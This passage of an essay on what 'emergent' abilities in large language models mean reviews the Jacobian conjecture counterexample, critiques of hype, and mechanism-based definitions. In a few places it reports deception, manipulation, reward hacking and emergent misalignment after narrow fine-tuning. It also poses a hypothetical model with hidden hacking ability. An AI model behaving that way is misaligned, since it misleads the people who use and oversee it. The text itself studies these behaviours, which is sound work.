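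The Jacobian conjecture is a good example. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one set of coordinates into another. It proposed that if such a map can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed as a whole. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable 5, as Monash Lens recounts in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the map.

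The counterexample is easy to check, since it sends three different points to the same place, but it was harder to find. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao counted 1,299 equations that had to hold at once, far more than the 120 adjustable coefficients in a general polynomial of that degree, and judged brute force highly unlikely to succeed. Mathematicians have since explained the example using familiar ideas. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic splits into three linear factors, so there are three ways to produce it, and the construction builds on this fact.

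The answer can't have been in the training data, because nobody had found it yet. When Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude about the conjecture a couple of days after the announcement, Claude replied that no counterexample existed. Whether Fable's result meets Definition 3.5 depends on how we describe the "property", which the definition doesn't specify. The result qualifies if the property is producing this particular map, but not if it is the ability to do research in algebra, because the model had learned from a great deal of mathematics.

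The other definitions don't fit the discovery much better. Definition 3.6 doesn't apply, because AI companies deliberately train their models to do mathematics. Applying Definition 3.3 or 3.4 would require giving smaller models the same problem. Definition 3.2 fits best, since the model drew on mathematics it had learned, but Rogers and Luccioni dismissed that definition as just a description of successful training. They were right that the word "emergent" adds nothing there, but learning from data turned out to make far more possible than they expected.

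### The charge of hype

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the word "emergent". After the Bengali broadcast, she tweeted that "emergent properties" seemed to be "the respectable way of saying AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could learn on its own and outperform people). She told BuzzFeed News that technology leaders make it harder to write appropriate regulation when they invite the public to believe in mysterious emergent properties. She argued that companies should answer for what they release and not shift that responsibility onto the systems.

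Bender's blog was harsher about AI boosters who compare their systems with people. Fox News quoted Bender as writing that such boosters are trying either to "evade accountability" or to sell their system as a "mysterious, magical, autonomous being". According to AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots*, Pelley had asked Pichai why Google released a system it didn't fully understand, and Pichai answered that nobody fully understands the human mind either. Bender's point was that nobody releases human minds as products. The same point applies to "emergent" when a company uses the word in place of an explanation.

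Rogers and Luccioni direct a milder version of the charge at their own colleagues. They write that researchers who repeat any of the five claims uncritically add to "narratives shaped by business interests" and may mislead the public and themselves. They also warn that if people believe a model's abilities simply emerge, it can seem that nobody could, or needs to, specify when the model is safe to use. Companies may then release it without good evidence that it works for everyone, including speakers of less common languages.

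The Bengali episode supports the charge about the effects of hype, since a false story that flattered Google reached a national audience, but it is weaker evidence about motives. A university report had helped to popularise the term in 2021, and a company that boasts of abilities it couldn't predict also gives regulators a reason to step in. Rogers notes in *A sanity check on emergent properties*, the abstract of a 2023 talk, that some people consider these properties dangerous enough to threaten humanity, so the term can be used to raise alarm as well as to advertise. Dropping it probably wouldn't end the hype. By January 2026 Bender was making the same complaint about "AI". Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) quotes the remark that companies use that term to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

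People who worry about safety can accept most of this and still care about the phenomenon. Developers can't guard against an ability they don't know a model has, whether or not it came from the training data. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the abilities were "still unpredictable" even after Schaeffer and colleagues' critique. Wei wanted better forecasts partly because what emerges "includes risks as well as abilities". Berti and colleagues list deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) among the harmful behaviours.

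From this point of view, Definition 3.6 should be taken seriously. A model might learn from obscure web pages how to break into a particular kind of computer system, and its developers might release it without knowing it was dangerous. Rogers and Luccioni could rightly say that there is nothing mysterious about this ability, but calling it "learned" only identifies where it came from and doesn't help anyone find it before release. To find it, the developers need to test the model and examine its data.

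Rogers and Luccioni propose a modest remedy, which is for researchers to begin a paper by stating what they mean by any common but vague term. They accept that they can't control how journalists use it. In the 2025 lecture, Rogers added that researchers are free to work from hypotheses and assumptions if they label them as such. Google could have met this standard in the Bengali case by saying that it hadn't set out to train PaLM to translate and hadn't yet checked the training data for translations.

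## The case for requiring an internal mechanism, and what the surveys concluded

The mechanism sense of "emergent" requires evidence from inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that an ability should be called emergent only if the model succeeds at the task and has also formed a simpler internal representation that accounts for its success.

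### Fluids and molecules

Tracking every molecule in a litre of water would take about 2 × 10²⁶ numbers, because each molecule has a position and a momentum in three dimensions. Fluid dynamics can predict how the water will flow through a pipe using only a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure. Physicists call this coarse-graining, which means describing a system by a few higher-level variables instead of its many small parts. The laws that connect those variables form an effective theory.

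An effective theory works because the bulk quantities "screen off" the molecules, meaning that once you know the bulk quantities, learning where a particular molecule is doesn't improve the forecast. If *M* is the bulk description now, *M*′ the bulk description later and *X* the state of every molecule now, then P(*M*′ | *M*, *X*) = P(*M*′ | *M*), at least approximately.

In an LLM, the weights and activations (the numbers the network computes while processing a prompt) take the place of the molecules. To show emergence, researchers would have to find a few internal variables that predict the model's behaviour by themselves and also help explain it. The probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens predict its answer very well, but they don't explain it because they are only another description of the output.

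Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that the word typically applies when at least some of them hold.

| Condition | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more parts of the same kind produces a new organisation with a simpler description | Molecules forming a fluid |
| Criticality | The organisation changes rapidly at some value of a control variable | A phase transition as temperature changes |
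| Compression | The system uses a compressed internal representation to work better | A model of a game board inside a network trained on moves |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small "alphabet" from which it can build many cases | Filters in the early visual system |
| Generalisation | What the system learned for one task helps it with others | Spatial maps in the brain that also handle non-spatial information |

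The list of five conditions is less strict than the principle behind it. It requires only one or more of them to hold, and researchers can observe generalisation from outside, so a model might qualify without anyone examining its internals. But Krakauer and colleagues also say that a claim of emergence requires, at minimum, relevant coarse-grained variables. The conditions therefore make more sense as kinds of evidence for a simpler description than as substitutes for one.

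### Why a benchmark curve is not enough

A quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed. Nobody designed its atoms to do this, and no single atom does it. Krakauer and colleagues call such systems "knowledge-out", because simple, nearly identical parts following simple rules produce complicated structure. LLMs are "knowledge-in" systems, like brains and economies. Complicated behaviour is less surprising in LLMs because they absorb complicated structure from their surroundings and training adjusts every weight individually.

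Knowledge-in systems can still show emergence. Evolution shaped how each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to them, but the flock has collective behaviour that we can describe without tracking each bird. To make a similar claim about an LLM, researchers need to identify the overall property and the local mechanism that produces it. The claim becomes weaker the more of the world the training text already captures. At the extreme, a network might have an internal variable for every regularity in its data and no compression. Rogers and Luccioni treated relevant training data as grounds for rejecting a claim of emergence, whereas Krakauer and colleagues think it raises the burden of proof.

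By their standard, the argument about metrics can't settle whether an ability is emergent. Fluid dynamics is an effective theory whether or not anything changes abruptly, so a smooth curve doesn't rule out emergence. Nor is a sharp curve enough to establish it, since a computer program may do nothing useful until its programmer adds the final loop, and then work perfectly, without any new level of description having appeared. The comparison with freezing water is also weak, because temperature is a single number, whereas "scale" stands for billions of interdependent parameters, a huge body of text, or both.

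For a similar reason, Krakauer and colleagues reject some researchers' proposal that "double descent" is a sign of emergence. In double descent, a network's test error falls as the network grows, then rises, then falls again, and ordinary linear regression can produce the same pattern. They are more persuaded by Guth and Ménard's finding that, in an image-processing network, the peak of the curve coincided with a change in the statistical structure of the weights. The curve was useful there because it showed the researchers where to look for that change.

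Their best-known candidate for emergence among language-style models is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, and the example involves no scaling. They still hesitate to call this emergence, because a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and they see only weak evidence that the representation drives the network's predictions.

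### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator contains many efficient methods for arithmetic, but it can't draw analogies between them or adapt them to a new purpose. People do this constantly, as when physicists reused the inverse-square law to describe gravity, electrostatics and sound. In this view, intelligence means doing "more with less", and LLMs have shown capability at best. Krakauer and colleagues expect many of those capabilities to exceed human ones, as calculators' arithmetic already does.

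Part of their evidence comes from researchers at Anthropic, who reported that they could faithfully describe a model's mechanisms only with "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". That counts against a compact internal theory, but the researchers may not have found the right variables yet. A record of every molecular collision in a litre of water would also be enormous, even though a few variables, such as temperature and pressure, describe much of the water's behaviour.

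Krakauer and colleagues also cite an experiment in which monkeys and people learned two sets of arbitrary pairings. Through trial and error, both developed a pattern of brain activity that encoded which set applied. People could form the same pattern in minutes when given a spoken explanation. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has demonstrated this in an LLM. LLMs do change their behaviour immediately when a prompt contains new instructions, so the missing evidence is about how those instructions affect the model's internal organisation.

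The definition concerns economy, so results alone can't satisfy it. Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture would count only as capability until someone showed how the model found it. This position is consistent, but it means we can infer little about what LLMs will be able to do from the label "merely capable."

### Whether every ability of a network is emergent

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Havlík (2025) also thinks that Wei and colleagues' definition ignores what happens inside the model. He calls it "too phenomenological", meaning that it describes only outward behaviour. If developers had only ever built very large models, they would have no small models for comparison and couldn't call any ability emergent under the definition, but the abilities would still exist and would have arisen in the same way.

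Havlík is much more willing than Krakauer and colleagues to call the abilities of language models emergent. Each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, but the whole network can translate or write code. Nobody can derive those abilities from a description of the neurons, so he considers them emergent in the same sense as collective phenomena in physics, chemistry and biology. He compares this to what the philosopher Mark Bedau calls "underivability except by simulation", since you have to train a network to find out what it will learn. He also cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can alter the trained network as much as replacing all the starting weights.

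That sensitivity makes the final weights hard to predict, but two networks with very different weights may have the same abilities. Developers also forecast loss with power laws. Havlík himself quotes the discoverers of these scaling laws, who compare the laws to the ideal gas law, an effective theory.

He also argues that the definitions Rogers and Luccioni collected describe aspects of one phenomenon and are not competing alternatives. But these aspects can occur separately, as they do in addition with a scratchpad.

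Havlík's philosophical sense of "emergent" may be sound, but it gives no reason to single out LLMs. Its main problem, as with the complex-systems sense that CSET describes, is that it includes too much. A small classifier trained to separate favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones also meets his standard, because no single neuron in it can recognise a bad review. Rogers and Luccioni rejected "learned from the training data" as a definition for much the same reason.

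Havlík doubts that explaining the mechanism is a satisfactory goal, since nobody could deduce a network's general behaviour from a detailed account of every neuron. Krakauer and colleagues ask instead for a higher-level description, which researchers have sometimes found. One example is "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly begins to solve new ones. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep-learning theory, Zhao (2026) notes that when networks learn modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), researchers can track the parts of the eventual algorithm before test scores jump.

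### How Berti and colleagues changed their standard

Berti and colleagues collected the papers for the main section of their survey by searching Google Scholar for "Emergent Abilities" together with "Large Language model". This search mostly finds papers that use Wei and colleagues' phrase and can miss those that describe similar events as "phase changes" or "breakthroughs". Krakauer and colleagues observed that most of the roughly 100 papers in Berti's survey equate emergence with discontinuous improvement, but the search would favour such papers.

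The survey sets out five definitions. The first is an 1877 passage by George Henry Lewes about successive stages of evolution, and the next three are Anderson's and Hopfield's accounts of complex systems and Wei and colleagues' definition. The fifth equates emergent abilities with in-context learning, a definition Berti and colleagues attribute to "tacit consensus in the media". These definitions conflict. Hopfield's covers every computation an LLM performs, while Wei and colleagues' requires a large and unpredictable gain. In-context learning can improve gradually, so it need not meet Wei and colleagues' definition.

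In the original version of their survey, from March 2025, Berti and colleagues wrote that Anderson's definition still "holds true in the LLM era". In a footnote, they suggested treating orders of magnitude in parameters and training computation as his levels of complexity. But Anderson's levels were fields such as physics, chemistry and biology, each with its own laws. A model with ten times as many parameters doesn't belong to a new level unless it also needs a new description. Krakauer and colleagues cited the survey as an example of how discussions of LLMs overlook effective theories.

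Berti and colleagues accepted the point, and the current version of their survey turns Krakauer and colleagues' criterion into three tests. A circuit, meaning a group of components that together perform some operation, must track the ability, and intervening on the circuit must change the behaviour. The circuit must also screen off the individual weights, meaning that once the state of the circuit is known, the weights don't help predict the behaviour. Berti and colleagues admit that nobody has applied these tests to most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list, so most of the field's standard examples are still only candidates for emergence.

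The new version also covers much more research on mechanisms than the old one, which had only a short section about one paper on arithmetic. The strongest addition is a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues of simple abstract patterns, such as ABA and ABB. Some components turn the words in a prompt into abstract variables, others continue the pattern, and a third group turns the result back into a word. A simple decoder could read the variables with over 98% accuracy, even for words it hadn't encountered. The researchers also disabled components (ablation) to test whether the mechanism mattered. Four GPT-2 models lacked robust versions of the first group and did badly at the task. This evidence comes close to meeting all three tests, although GPT-2 differs from the newer models in its training as well as its size.

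Other additions meet less of the standard. Dong and colleagues predicted features of a model's response, such as its length, from the network's internal state before the model produced a word. This shows that the information is present in that state, but not that the model uses it.

Some of the best evidence concerns emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. Soligo and colleagues found a single direction that produced misaligned answers up to half the time when added to a model's activations. Removing a direction taken from one fine-tuned model cut misalignment in others by 78–90%. Berti and colleagues also describe the effect as limited to more capable models "in the sense of" Wei and colleagues, because misaligned answers rose from about 20% in GPT-4o to 50% in GPT-4.1. But the effect was already present in GPT-4o, and the evidence about the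 internal direction is much more convincing without the claim that it is limited to more capable models.

Berti and colleagues don't apply their standard consistently. They organise the main review around Wei and colleagues' definition, then in the section on harmful behaviour they switch to calling an ability emergent if it "develops implicitly". They depart further from the three tests when they discuss reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to produce desirable outputs. They report that OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on the ARC-AGI puzzles, against about 13% for its predecessor o1. From benchmark scores alone, they argue that this strongly suggests planning and self-reflection have become emergent abilities.

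The way these models are trained also casts doubt on the phrase "develops implicitly". In one method that Berti and colleagues review, developers rewarded longer answers with explicit intermediate steps, and the models began to backtrack and check their work. Without that extra reward, similar behaviour appeared in only one of the combinations of model and subject the researchers tested. The developers didn't specify backtracking, but they rewarded the kind of answer in which it is useful. Berti and colleagues also mention a study that separated planning words from routine calculation in the models' output and found that improvement shifted from calculation to planning during training. This finding describes how the behaviour develops more clearly than a test score does, but it doesn't identify a circuit.

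Berti and colleagues use both standards even in their conclusion. They first write that unpredictability and large leaps with scale "underscore the essence" of emergent abilities, then that the next phase of the debate will probably focus on whether models have undergone a parsimonious internal reorganisation.

### Attention patterns in small models

The study of Pythia models by Baherwani and colleagues, published in June 2026, is a good case for trying the three tests. When a model predicts the next token, components called attention heads determine how much it draws on each earlier token. In the repeated-sequence task, the model had to supply the last digit of the repetition.

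The researchers tested saved versions of each model from different points in training and found the first that gave the right answer. In the version just before it, some heads spread their attention roughly evenly. In the successful version, one head attended to the previous token, and another attended to the token the model needed to copy. Together, these two heads let a model find its place in the earlier sequence and retrieve the token that came next.

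To test whether the patterns caused the improvement, the researchers ran the same prompt through the successful copy, recorded its attention patterns and inserted them into the earlier copy without changing its weights. They tried one head at a time and ranked the heads by how much each raised the probability of the right digit. They then inserted the patterns of up to 16 heads together, which closed most of the gap between the two copies. They found similar results for continuing a numbered list and for working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

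The patterns therefore track the ability, and intervening on them changes the behaviour, so the study meets the first two tests for these tasks. But the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the answer and then measured the chosen heads' combined effect, and they didn't run the reverse experiment of removing the patterns from the successful copy. Separate experiments on artificial tasks support their claim that attention is the bottleneck. On one puzzle, a network had made almost no progress after 10,000 training steps, but it learned the task in under 1,000 when the researchers biased its attention towards the relevant positions.

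The third test, screening off, is only partly met. "Find the earlier match and copy what followed" is a simple description that predicts the answer without mentioning weights. But the ability appeared at different times for different sequences in the same model, and the important heads varied. In the 410-million-parameter models, two sequences shared, on average, only about six of their top 16 heads, though that is nearly five times the overlap expected by chance. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that one circuit performs the copying and another controls when it is used. Until someone identifies the second circuit, the simple description can't predict when a model will apply the rule. The researchers also acknowledge that their models are small and the tasks elementary.

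### Stating the sequence and the measure

A July 2026 monograph by Zhilin Zhao of Sun Yat-sen University (not the Zhao who studied random seeds) proposes a definition that would make such claims easier to compare. Researchers must first specify a sequence of models *M*ₛ, where *s* could be size, training time or the diversity of the data, as well as the questions and the scoring rule. The ability *A*ₛ(λ) is then the average score of model *M*ₛ on questions of type λ, such as sums of a given length.

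An ability is a candidate for emergence if its curve is smooth for every model in the sequence but approaches a sharp threshold as *s* increases. For example, if λ is the number of digits in a sum, *A*ₛ(λ) = 1/(1 + e^(*s*(λ − 10))) falls smoothly with λ for any finite *s*. As *s* grows, it approaches 1 for sums shorter than ten digits and 0 for longer ones. Real models can therefore give smooth results even if the limit is sharp. But this threshold separates types of question, whereas Wei and colleagues' graphs show a jump as the models change. A limit is also hard to establish from the few sizes that most developers train.

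Zhao reserves "mechanistic emergence" for cases where the score depends on an internal mechanism that differs qualitatively from the one in small models, and says the evidence should include a feature or circuit that predicts the ability, an ablation that removes it, a patch that restores it, and a mathematical model that predicts the threshold. Baherwani and colleagues study successive copies of one model during training and measure the probability of the correct next token. They supply the circuit and the patch, but not the ablation or a mathematical model that predicts when the ability will appear.
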